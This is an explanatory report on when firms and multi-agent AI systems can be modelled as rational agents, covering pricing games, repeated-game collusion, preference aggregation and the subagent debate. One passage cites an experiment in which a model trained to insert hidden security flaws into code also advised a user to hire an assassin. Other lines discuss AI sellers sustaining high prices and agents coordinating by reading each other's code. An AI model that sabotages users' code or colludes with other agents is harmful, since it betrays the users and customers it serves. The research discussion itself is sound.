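# Modelling multi-agent AI systems and firms as rational agents

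## What it means to treat a group as a rational agent

Treating a group as a rational agent means predicting its behaviour by assuming that the group as a whole has aims and beliefs and chooses whatever best serves those aims. Economists do this when they write that a firm maximises profit, as do journalists when they report that one country wants something another opposes. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now do it for multi-agent systems, in which several artificial agents with common or differing goals act in a shared environment.

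In this report, a "rational agent" is a system whose choices can be described as maximising the expected value of one stable utility function, given the system's beliefs. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent's aims need not be good, so the term includes a swindler who plans well. It may exclude a kind person whose preferences reverse between morning and noon.

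### One player or many

An analyst can apply the idea of a rational agent to a company of a thousand employees, or a system of a thousand AI agents, at either of two levels. The analyst can treat the whole group as one player with one utility function and work out which action maximises it. A model of a profit-maximising firm works at this level and does not represent the people inside the firm. Or the analyst can treat each member as a player with its own utility function and predict the group's behaviour by finding an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no member could do better by changing only its own.

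In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a player may be an individual or a group of individuals making a decision (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994, *A course in game theory*). Osborne and Rubinstein also distinguish models that start from the actions of single players from models that start from the joint actions of groups, and they reject the view that the individual level is more basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* lists "a person, a bear, a bee, a firm or a country" as possible agents.

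In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give a behavioural criterion for treating a group, such as a firm, as an agent. They write that everyday remarks about what a company or country wants are usually approximations, but can still help people make predictions. They therefore call a group a "group agent" when assuming that its joint actions are rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. The criterion does not require a leader, a shared plan or a group mind.

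A group whose members are all rational does not necessarily act as a rational agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that commentators have drawn, perhaps anachronistically, from Plato's remarks on the Battle of Delium. A soldier at the front reasons that if his side is going to win, his own contribution will hardly matter, and if it is going to lose, he will risk his life for nothing. Either way, he does better to run. Every other soldier can reason the same way, so the whole army flees, even if each of them would have preferred that all stand and fight. An analyst who modelled the individual soldiers would have predicted this rout, whereas one who modelled the army as a single player that wanted victory would have predicted a battle.

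Armies shoot deserters because a soldier may otherwise do better by running away. The penalty changes what is best for each soldier, so the army behaves much more like the single player in the first analyst's model. Whether a group acts as one agent is a separate question from whether its members act as rational players.

### What a utility function commits the analyst to

Early economists thought of utility as the amount of satisfaction a person feels, a definition that is hard to apply to a firm. Paul Samuelson redefined it in 1938. On his approach, an agent's utility is whatever its behaviour consistently tends to bring about, and an agent is anything that an observer can accurately describe as maximising a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that these definitions are circular, but defends them as a way of fixing the terms of an inquiry. The definitions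 also don't require an agent to deliberate. Natural, cultural or market selection can produce behaviour that fits a utility function, so a firm might count as a profit maximiser merely because its less profitable rivals have closed.

A definition this loose can fit anything. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that every decision is optimal for a utility function that gives all outcomes the same number. A model with such a function never makes a false prediction because it doesn't rule out any decision. The claim that a group is a rational agent has substance only if the analyst names the utility function in advance, as economists do with profit, or requires one function to account for the group's choices across many different situations.

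### A pricing game between two sellers

A small game illustrates the remaining definitions. Two sellers, A and B, offer the same product, and each sets a low or high price without knowing the other's choice. Each cares only about its own profit, so profit can serve as utility. The first number in each cell is A's profit and the second is B's.

| | B prices low | B prices high |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices low** | 10, 10 | 22, 5 |
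| **A prices high** | 5, 22 | 15, 15 |

If both sellers price high, each earns 15. If only one prices low, it takes most of the customers and earns 22, while the other earns 5. If both price low, they split the customers at a thin margin and earn 10 each.

Seller A does not know B's price, so it compares its options by expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If A thinks B is equally likely to price low or high, pricing low has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 22 = 16, and pricing high has 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 15 = 10, so A should price low. A player's best response is the choice with the highest expected utility, given what the others do. In this game, pricing low is A's best response whatever A believes about B's price. If p is the probability that B prices high, the expected utility of pricing low exceeds that of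 pricing high by 5 + 2p, which is positive for every p from 0 to 1. The same reasoning applies to B.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone, so every player "does best by playing his strategy if the others do the same" (*Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games*, 2012). If both prices are high, either seller can raise its payoff from 15 to 22 by cutting its price. If only one seller's price is high, that seller can raise its payoff from 5 to 10 by cutting too. If both prices are low, a seller that raises its price reduces its payoff from 10 to 5. The only equilibrium is therefore for both sellers to set low prices, although both would be better off with high prices, at 15 each. Game theorists call any game with this ranking of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma.

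Many games have no equilibrium in which each player picks one action. When a fugitive chooses which bridge to cross and a pursuer chooses where to wait, one of them would always want to switch. The mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, meaning that they choose at random with set probabilities. The members-as-players model therefore always gives at least one prediction for such a game. Nash's theorem does not guarantee that the equilibrium is unique or that real players will find it.

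If both shops instead belong to one owner who cares about total profit, the owner prices high in both, because two high prices bring in 30, one low and one high bring in 27, and two low prices bring in 20. The model predicted low prices when each shop was a separate player. The table and the assumption of rationality are the same in both cases, so the prediction changes only because the analyst now treats the two shops as one player.

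### The same game, played repeatedly

Real sellers usually compete with each other more than once. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choices many times, so each can reward or punish what the others did earlier. Comparing profits over time requires a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values next period's profit relative to this period's. If each period is a month and the discount factor is 0.9, a profit of 10 next month is worth 9 today, and the same profit a month later is worth 8.1. The discount factor can also represent the chance that there will be another round. Experimenters usually create it this way in the laboratory, by having the game continue with a fixed probability after each round.

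Suppose both sellers follow this strategy: price high until someone undercuts, then price low for ever. Would either of them gain by undercutting? Write δ for the discount factor. A seller that keeps its price high earns 15 in every round, which is worth

15 + 15δ + 15δ² + … = 15/(1 − δ).

A seller that undercuts earns 22 once. After that the other seller prices low for ever, and the best it can do is price low as well and earn 10 per round. That is worth

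22 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 22 + 10δ/(1 − δ).

High prices hold if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 15 ≥ 22(1 − δ) + 10δ, or 15 ≥ 22 − 12δ, and so

δ ≥ (22 − 15)/(22 − 10) = 7/12, or about 0.58.

The numerator, 7, is the one-time gain from undercutting. The denominator, 12, is the difference between what a cheater earns in the round when it undercuts and what it earns in each later round. At δ = 0.5, keeping the price high is worth 30 and undercutting is worth 32, so the arrangement collapses. At δ = 0.9, keeping the price high is worth 150 and undercutting only 112, so it holds. Delaying the price cut does not change the comparison, because each round offers the same choice as long as both have priced high so far.

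The threat also has to be believable. If a punishment would hurt the punisher, the punisher might not carry it out, and a rival who knew that would ignore the threat. This threat is believable because once a seller expects the other to price low forever, pricing low is its own best response in every round. The economist James Friedman had shown more generally that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to a one-round equilibrium by threatening to return to that equilibrium permanently.

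This breaks down if the sellers know which round is last. In that round neither has a future to protect, so both price low. They then have nothing to lose by pricing low in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, add that people often cooperate anyway when a game is long but finite. One explanation they discuss is that players are unsure about their opponents. If there is even a small chance that the other player is of a type that sticks to some "irrational" strategy, a normal player may benefit from keeping up a reputation for being of that type.

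Repetition also makes the two models harder to tell apart. An observer who sees high prices in both shops month after month may be looking at one owner, or at two patient rivals who fear each other's reaction. An accidental price cut in one shop would help distinguish them, because a single owner would correct the price and carry on, while rivals following the strategy above would price low from then on. To call a group an agent is to make claims about what would happen in circumstances that may never arise, and a record of smooth cooperation contains little evidence about those circumstances.

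### The folk theorem and the trouble with many equilibria

High prices in every round are only one of the outcomes that patient sellers can sustain. The general result is called the folk theorem because it circulated among game theorists in the 1950s before anyone published it. Under the theorem, any pattern of play that gives each player, on average, more than the player could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff can be a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, provided players discount the future little enough. The proof extends the argument about the two sellers. Everyone follows the pattern, and if one player departs from it, the others permanently hold that player to the lowest payoff they can enforce. If players are patient enough, this permanent loss outweighs the brief gain from departing.

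In the pricing game the floor is 10, because a seller can earn 10 by pricing low even if its rival always prices low. Any pair of averages that the table allows can therefore occur if both sellers get more than 10. The sellers might take turns undercutting each other, for an average of 13.5 each. They might also repeat a five-round cycle in which both price high in three rounds and A undercuts B in the other two, so that A averages 17.8 and B averages 11. Although B earns less than A, it has no reason to deviate if it is patient enough, because it would then earn only 10 a round from then on.

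Fudenberg and Maskin proved a stronger version, in which the players would want to carry out the punishments. It always holds for two players, but for three or more it needs a further condition that makes it possible to reward players individually for having punished a deviator. It also covers cases in which the players see one another's actions but not the random procedures behind them.

Low prices in every round are an equilibrium at every discount factor. Above the threshold, high prices are also an equilibrium, as are a great many patterns in between, so the theory doesn't predict which one will occur. The economist Jean Tirole called this multiplicity "an embarrassment of riches". A common response, which Tirole described as natural, is to assume that the firms will coordinate on an equilibrium that is Pareto-optimal for them, meaning that no change could benefit one firm without harming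 another.

Experiments with people do not support that assumption. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices in prisoner's dilemmas, most of which ended after a random number of rounds. It expresses the threshold as g/(1 + g), where g is the extra gain from betraying a cooperator divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. For the two sellers, g is 7/5, so the threshold is again 7/12.

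Participants opened with cooperation more often above the threshold, where an equilibrium could support it, than below. By their fifteenth repeated game, the rates were 53% above and 17% below. The gap was much smaller in the first game, 51% against 34%, so people needed practice before their behaviour moved towards the theory. Even then, above the threshold, nearly half of participants did not open with cooperation, and cooperation varied widely between games.

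Part of the variation comes from what a player loses by cooperating with someone who does not, which the threshold leaves out. In the pricing game, this loss is the drop from 10 to 5. A seller that thinks its rival is equally likely to follow the punishing strategy or always price low should open high only if δ is at least 12/17, or about 0.71. When δ is between 0.58 and 0.71, high prices are therefore an equilibrium, but opening high is risky. In the pooled data, 63% of experienced participants cooperated in the first round when the game passed this stricter test, compared with 20% when it did not. Even the stricter test left much unexplained. A modeller who knows the payoffs and the discount factor can tell which outcomes are possible and has some idea which are likely, but cannot deduce what a particular group will do.

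### Why artificial agents might fit the model, and why they might not

Before today's systems existed, Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, described the aim of AI research as building a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. The systems that most concern economists now are LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text) that takes actions over several steps to pursue a goal someone has given it, using tools such as a web browser or a company's ordering system. The goal can be very broad. In one example that economists like to cite, an agent is told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months.

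Both levels of modelling reappear in forecasts about such agents. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) imagine fully automated corporations that form "Group Agents" with motivations distinct from those of their parts. They also imagine economies of separate AI agents that each follow local incentives and coordinate through prices and auctions. A forecaster would predict the automated corporation's behaviour from its goals, and the economy's behaviour from the equilibrium among its agents.

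Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give reasons to expect economic models to apply to AI agents. Engineers build an AI system by choosing an objective, such as winning a game of Go or completing a coding task, and adjusting the system until it does well on that objective with the actions and information available. An economic agent is defined in similar terms, as something that does well on an objective with the actions and information it has. On this view, a standard economic model should describe an AI agent at least as well as it describes a person, who was not built this way. They add that language models are trained on text that includes economics textbooks.

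The weak point in the argument is the objective. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a text. They then adjust it, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, and finally add filters and standing instructions that users generally do not see. They do not write a utility function into the program at any step. Any aims the finished agent has are learned, and nobody can yet confidently identify them from its hundreds of billions of parameters. Hadfield and Koh conclude that although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

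Hadfield and Koh compare specifying a reward for an AI system to a problem economists know well, writing an employment contract. A contract cannot list every situation that might arise, so an employee can honour its wording and defeat its purpose. Some AI failures go further than exploiting a loophole. In one experiment that Hadfield and Koh cite, researchers trained a model to slip security flaws into the code that users requested. The model then also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin, which the original model had not done. The training objective had nothing to do with marriage or murder, so an economist who modelled the agent as maximising that objective could not have predicted the advice.

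This shows that the utility function an analyst would naturally write down was wrong, not that the agent had none. For prediction, having the wrong function is nearly as bad as there being no function to find. The analyst could instead infer the function from behaviour, but as already described, many functions fit the same choices, and they may predict different choices in the next situation.

Interaction can magnify small errors. Hadfield and Koh warn that slight differences between human and artificial behaviour may grow in equilibrium, and the pricing game is a simple example. With the strategy described above, two sellers can sustain high prices if their discount factor is 0.60 but not if it is 0.57. An analyst who misjudged the discount factor by 0.03 could therefore predict high prices when the sellers would charge low ones, or the reverse.

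Artificial players may also be able to do things that standard games leave out, such as reading one another's source code before acting. Economists have shown that this can make cooperation an equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma even when the players meet only once, because a program can commit to pricing high if and only if the other program contains the same commitment. Some players might also rewrite their own preferences during a game, or have their owners do it for them, and they would then no longer have the single stable utility function in the definition of a rational agent.

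The two models therefore rest on different assumptions. Predicting a group's behaviour from its members' equilibrium requires that each member choose consistently, as if it had one stable utility function, and that their interaction settle in an equilibrium, preferably one the analyst can identify. Treating the whole group as one player requires neither, since a firm might behave like a profit maximiser even if its employees choose inconsistently and never reach an equilibrium among themselves. It does require that the members' aims and beliefs combine into one set of aims and one set of beliefs for the group, and some common ways of combining them, including majority voting, can fail to produce either.

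## Combining members' preferences into one utility function

Even when each member has a utility function, majority voting can produce group preferences that no utility function can represent. Suppose a board of three directors must choose between building a plant (A), paying a dividend (B) and repaying debt (C). One director ranks them A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. In votes on each pair, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. A utility function for the board would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which is impossible.

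The board can still reach a decision, but the result depends on the order of the votes. If the board votes on A against B first, and then on the winner against C, it repays debt. If it starts with B against C, it builds the plant, and if it starts with C against A, it pays the dividend. An outsider could therefore infer little about the board's aims from its decision, which depends mostly on who set the agenda.

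The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and he and later writers studied voting methods one at a time in search of a better one. Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, started from the other end. He wrote down what an aggregation rule (here, a procedure that turns members' preferences into one preference for the group) ought to do, and asked which rules do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists his requirements in their modern form:

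- The rule accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No member is a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five requirements when there are at least three options and at least two members. The theorem concerns rules that must cope with any preferences at all, and a particular group may be luckier. If an odd number of directors disagree only about how much to spend, and each prefers amounts closer to a personal ideal, majority voting never produces a cycle. (Majority votes on questions of fact can contradict one another too.)

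Arrow also allowed the rule to use only members' rankings, so a director who slightly prefers the plant to the dividend counts as much as one who thinks the dividend would ruin the company. He chose this restriction because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. John Harsanyi worked out the consequences of adding them.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Choices between gambles carry information that rankings lack. A director who ranks the options A, B, C, and would just as soon have B for certain as a coin toss between A and C, must place B's utility exactly halfway between the other two. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent's choices between gambles, or "lotteries", fit the maximisation of expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

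- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** mixing both sides of a comparison with the same third lottery does not change the preference.
- **Continuity:** no outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.

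Harsanyi's theorem, published in 1955, begins with members who meet these conditions, which researchers have had to test for language models rather than assume. Harsanyi also assumed that the group itself maximises expected utility and that everyone uses the same probabilities. Finally, he imposed the Pareto condition: if every member prefers one lottery to another, so does the group, and if every member is indifferent, so is the group. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' functions, apart from a constant that makes no difference to its choices:

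U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

Later work on combining preferences under risk, such as *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), still starts from this result. To see why it holds, suppose each member gets the same expected utility from two lotteries. Every member is then indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's expected utility can therefore depend only on the members' expected utilities. Now let a coin toss decide between two lotteries. Each member values the toss at the average of its values for the two lotteries, and the group must do the same. A formula that preserves averages for every possible mixture must be a weighted sum. Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, but several later authors have given correct ones.

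The owner of both shops in the pricing game weights their profits equally. Suppose instead that a partnership runs the shops and gives A's profit a weight of w and B's a weight of 1 − w. If both prices are high, the weighted profit is 15 for any w. If A undercuts B, it is 22w + 5(1 − w), which exceeds 15 when w is above 10/17, or about 0.59. A partnership that weights the shops 60 to 40 would therefore have A undercut B, while one that weights them 55 to 45 would keep both prices high. Both partnerships are rational agents and satisfy the Pareto condition.

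Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, so an analyst has to base them on something else, such as shareholdings or bargaining power. The weights also mean nothing until someone fixes a scale for each member's utility, because doubling all of one member's utilities and halving that member's weight leaves every choice the same.

### When members hold different beliefs

The assumption of shared probabilities matters more than it seems to. Critch and Russell (2017) dropped it in *Servant of Many Masters*. They consider an agent, such as a robot or a corporation, that acts for two or more principals, meaning the people or organisations it serves. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from the whole. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and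 Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

The robot could cut the cake in half whatever its colour, which gives each of them 20. Or it could treat the disagreement as a bet, and give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer the bet, so the even split is not Pareto-optimal.

No fixed weights make the robot choose the bet. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. Giving Alice everything scores 30r, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r), and an even split scores 20. None of these scores depends on the colour, so the robot splits every cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, gives every cake to Alice if r is above 2/3, and gives every cake to Bob if r is below 1/3. At exactly 2/3, splitting ties with giving Alice everything, and the robot could use the colour to break the tie, but Bob would still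 expect no more than 20.

Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal agent has to shift the weights as it learns. It multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal gave to what the agent has observed. It uses each principal's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that principal. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the robot sees a red cake. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling to add up to 1. The robot then scores its three options as follows.

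| Weights (Alice, Bob) | All to Alice | Half each | All to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 (before it sees the cake) | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.9, 0.1 (after a red cake) | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| 0.1, 0.9 (after a green cake) | 3 | 20 | 27 |

The starting weights need not be equal. The robot would still choose the bet whenever Alice's starting weight is between 2/11 and 9/11. But the disagreement has to be large enough. If Alice and Bob started with equal weights but were each only 60% sure, a red cake would move the weights to 0.6 and 0.4. Giving Alice everything would then score 18, less than splitting the cake, so the robot would split it.

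The shifts accumulate over time. If the robot divides a new cake each day and Alice and Bob stick to their forecasts, their weights reach 81 to 1 after two red cakes, and a green one on the third day brings them back to 9 to 1. A principal whose forecasts keep failing loses almost all influence, even though it had expected to benefit from the terms. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the arrangement works only if the principals still honour the contract once they know who has lost. They also assume that each principal knows the other's beliefs and disagrees anyway. In practice, Bob might become less sure of green after hearing how confident Alice is.

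If the principals share the same beliefs, each observation multiplies their weights by the same number, so the ratio between the weights stays constant. Harsanyi's formula, which uses fixed weights, is therefore a special case. However, partners in a joint venture rarely make identical sales forecasts, and Critch and Russell suggest that contracts between parties with different beliefs will tend to contain implicit bets.

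The robot is still a single rational agent in one sense. Critch and Russell show that its policy is also the best policy for an agent that believes a hidden coin toss has placed it either in Alice's world, where Alice's beliefs and utilities hold, or in Bob's. The weights are the agent's probabilities for the two worlds, and a red cake is evidence that it is in Alice's. But to an observer who assumed that the robot cared only about who gets how much cake, its preferences would appear to depend on the cake's colour, even though nobody cares about the colour.

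There is also a case for refusing the bet. If red has probability p, the bet gives Alice 30p and Bob 30(1 − p) on average. That totals 30, against 40 for the even split, so no single value of p gives both of them more than 20. They agree on the bet only because their beliefs conflict, which economists call "spurious unanimity". A planner with one belief and equal weights would refuse the bet and so violate the Pareto condition.

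Suppose a planner must follow the members whenever they all agree, and must never rank one option at least as high as another unless some member does too. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that such a planner can respect every member's preferences only if all of them share a single probability distribution. In a related setting, where members' tastes are sufficiently diverse, *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) shows that even slightly different beliefs can force the planner to judge everything by one individual's preferences. These results apply to planners whose tastes do not depend on the facts, so they do not cover Critch and Russell's robot, which uses what it observes to determine whose tastes count most.

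### Whether groups have to maximise anything

Harsanyi assumed that the group maximises expected utility. Coherence arguments are meant to justify that assumption. Suppose the board with the cyclical votes has settled on repaying debt, and an adviser charges a small fee for each change of plan. A majority will pay to switch from debt to the dividend, then to the plant, and then back to debt. The board has then paid three fees to end up where it started, which philosophers call a money pump.

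The general argument is that any agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another available to it. Capable agents would avoid such strategies, so they must maximise expected utility. If that is right, competition should push surviving firms, markets and teams of AI agents towards behaving as single rational agents, since rivals would drain the resources of those that did not.

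The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the theorems cited to show that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid exploitation do not establish this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links expected utility to four conditions on preferences but does not mention exploitation. "Dutch book" theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which is also often cited, assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments are meant to connect preferences to exploitation, but they need further assumptions, and Thornley thinks one of these is doubtful.

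He mainly objects to the assumption of completeness. Suppose a family cannot choose between a house by the sea and a house near the grandparents. If the family were indifferent, a £500 discount on either house would make them choose that one. If they still cannot choose after the discount, they have a gap in their preferences, and no utility function can represent them. It would have to give the seaside house a higher number with the discount than without it, yet both numbers would have to equal the number for the house near the grandparents.

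A dealer could exploit the family by getting it to trade the discounted seaside house for the house near the grandparents, and then trade that for the seaside house at full price. The family would end up with something worse than it had at first. But its preferences don't force it to make the last trade. It can adopt a rule of never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down, which prevents the exploitation without requiring it to act against any preference. An agent with incomplete preferences and a good memory can therefore avoid exploitation without maximising a utility function. Thornley's argument doesn't extend to the board, because the board's preferences run in a circle.

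### Committees whose members hold vetoes

Groups easily acquire incomplete preferences. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a two-member committee that chooses a pizza and must agree unanimously to any change. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. Both will accept a move from plain cheese to either topping, or from one topping to both, but the committee will not switch between pepperoni and mushrooms in either direction.

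An outsider cannot money-pump this committee. Each trade it accepts leaves every member at least as well off, so no series of trades can make any member worse off. Wentworth also showed that, conversely, a committee of utility maximisers with vetoes can reproduce any system's preferences over a finite set of options if those preferences contain no cycles. He inferred that analysts could often model a system as such a committee instead of as a single rational agent.

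Markets were Wentworth's leading example. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, describes two people, Alice and Bob, who trade peppers and mushrooms at three peppers per mushroom. Alice cares relatively more about peppers than Bob does. An outsider offers them 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. The market accepts if Alice holds nearly all the wealth and refuses if Bob does, although the price is the same in both cases. No utility function over the market's total stock of peppers and mushrooms predicts both responses, because the response depends on who owns what.

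Soares replied that the analyst had chosen the wrong outcomes, because a market can have preferences over who gets which goods, and these may well be consistent. Wentworth answered that a group with vetoes still passes up gains. One offer would take one pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although accepting both would leave Alice two peppers richer and Bob no poorer. Avoiding money pumps is therefore a weaker condition than taking every sure gain, and a utility maximiser meets both.

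According to Soares, competent members would accept both offers and Alice would give Bob one pepper, leaving each of them one pepper better off. Members can sometimes gain from cooperating even if side payments are banned. Suppose Alice and Bob know that they will receive one of two equally likely offers: either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. If they agree in advance to accept whichever comes, each gains $499,999.50 on average.

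Wentworth later accepted much of this. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he published with a colleague in 2023, withdraws the claim that a group has no reason to complete its preferences. Its new example is two friends, David and John, who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping.

| | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

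John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. If those are the only trades available, they stay with mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni. They could sign a contract in which each gives up one veto, but they may have to randomise to keep it fair. Suppose that, over many evenings, John's concession would turn ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy, while David's would turn twenty anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. If David's concession takes effect with probability one half, the expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same. On average, ten mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, and each friend gains 1 unit of utility per pizza.

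A contract of this sort can help whenever the group prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Wentworth's first committee did not meet that condition. A utility function of 0 for plain cheese, 1 for either topping and 2 for both describes its choices, provided that it keeps its current pizza when two options tie. As with the family's £500 discount, the condition holds if the committee is also offered a slightly better pepperoni pizza, because the mushroom lover would veto a switch from mushroom to either pepperoni pizza.

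Thornley responds that the friends needed foresight more than complete preferences. If they had known that a trade from anchovy to pepperoni would follow, they could have accepted anchovy as a step towards it, without filling the gap in their preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* cautions that members with different beliefs about future offers may find no probabilities that suit them both, although bets or insurance might help. Wentworth and his colleague also taunt economists, most of whom deny that real markets behave like one agent, by asking why nobody has grown rich arranging the missing contracts. The most likely answer is that such contracts are expensive to write and enforce. Soares readily granted that many existing systems are bad at taking sure gains. So a veto-holding committee may be a fair description of many groups today, even if their members would gain from becoming more like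 a single agent.

### Coalitions bound by procedures

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the weighted sum is the wrong target for such members. In *Coalitional agency* he proposes treating an agent as a coalition of parts that bargain with one another and keep their agreements. He extends the idea to companies and to countries such as the United States, which began as a coalition of states. He calls the proposal speculative and vague.

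Ngo has since developed it with his own cake example. If Alice's and Bob's utilities are proportional to how much cake they get, maximising a weighted sum of those utilities gives the whole cake to whoever has the larger weight. With equal weights, every division of the cake has the same total utility, so the smallest bribe could decide who gets all of it. Alice and Bob might well prefer a fair coin toss, but an agent that maximises expected utility cannot strictly prefer a toss between two options to both of the options.

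A merged agent also has to learn its members' utilities from the members, who can lie. Suppose a head office funds whichever of two departments reports the more valuable project. The projects are really worth 6 and 8, so the department with the weaker project can win by reporting 9. An auction in which the higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid removes this incentive to lie. A department that bid 9 for a project worth 6 would win, pay 8 and lose 2, so it does best to bid 6. A procedure like this, in which each member does best by being honest, is called incentive-compatible.

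Ngo suggests that rational agents forming a group would bargain over decision procedures instead of a utility function. In his sketch, the members settle the group's beliefs through a prediction market, choose its plans by auction and set its values by vote. An analyst could infer the group's beliefs from the market prices and its goals from the votes. The simpler procedures he discusses, such as letting each member make one type of decision, may produce choices that fit no stable set of goals.

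Commenters defended the single utility function. Members with shared beliefs would not settle for a deal if another were better for all of them, so they should end up with a Pareto-optimal one, and every such deal maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. If several divisions tie, the members can toss a coin once, at the start, and build whichever maximiser it selects. Someone whose utility is proportional to cake loses nothing by this, because a half chance of the whole cake is worth as much to them as half the cake. Side payments can deal with other imbalances, as Alice's spare pepper did.

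Ngo replies that the loser of the toss now has a strong incentive to break the agreement, and that each side had one to exaggerate while negotiating it. Ngo and the commenters are right about different groups. The commenters' mathematics holds if members can verify one another's aims and enforce a deal permanently. Shareholders come fairly close to meeting these conditions, because they want much the same thing and can enforce agreements in court. Ngo accepts that companies merge relatively easily because shareholder value is a simple goal. His account looks more realistic for parties in a coalition government or AI agents whose aims nobody can inspect, but he does not yet have a formal theory that would turn it into predictions.

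### When pooling benefits every member

One strand of this work does have theorems. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) represents each member as a probability distribution over outcomes and takes its utility for an outcome to be the logarithm of the probability it assigns. Each member therefore prefers the outcomes it considers more likely. This assumption has a rationale for language models, which are trained to give a high log-probability to the text they see, but it is odd for a shareholder.

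The group can combine the distributions by linear pooling, which takes their weighted average, or by logarithmic pooling, which multiplies them:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ.

Here o is an outcome and the β's are weights that add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the members' utilities, so logarithmic pooling is Harsanyi's formula with the result converted back into probabilities. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own.

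Lee and colleagues proved that linear pooling can never make some members better off without making another worse off. The same is true of logarithmic pooling when there are only two outcomes and two members who disagree, but with three or more outcomes it can benefit everyone. Suppose two members both give 90% to the same outcome, but one gives the remaining two outcomes 8% and 2% while the other gives them 2% and 8%. With equal weights, logarithmic pooling gives about 91.8% to the outcome they both favour and 4.1% to each of the others. Each member's expected utility rises from −0.375 to −0.360, because multiplying their probabilities shifts probability from the outcomes they disagree about to the one they both favour. Linear pooling would leave that outcome at 90% and lower each member's expected utility to −0.417.

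This example works because the members strongly agree. If both give the shared outcome only 50%, and one splits the rest 30% to 20% while the other splits it 20% to 30%, logarithmic pooling leaves both slightly worse off. Lee and colleagues also proved that for some sets of members, no positive weights let every member gain. Even when every member does gain, a member's own parts may not all gain. For example, a department could be better off inside a company while one of the department's teams is worse off.

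## Combining members' judgments into one set of beliefs

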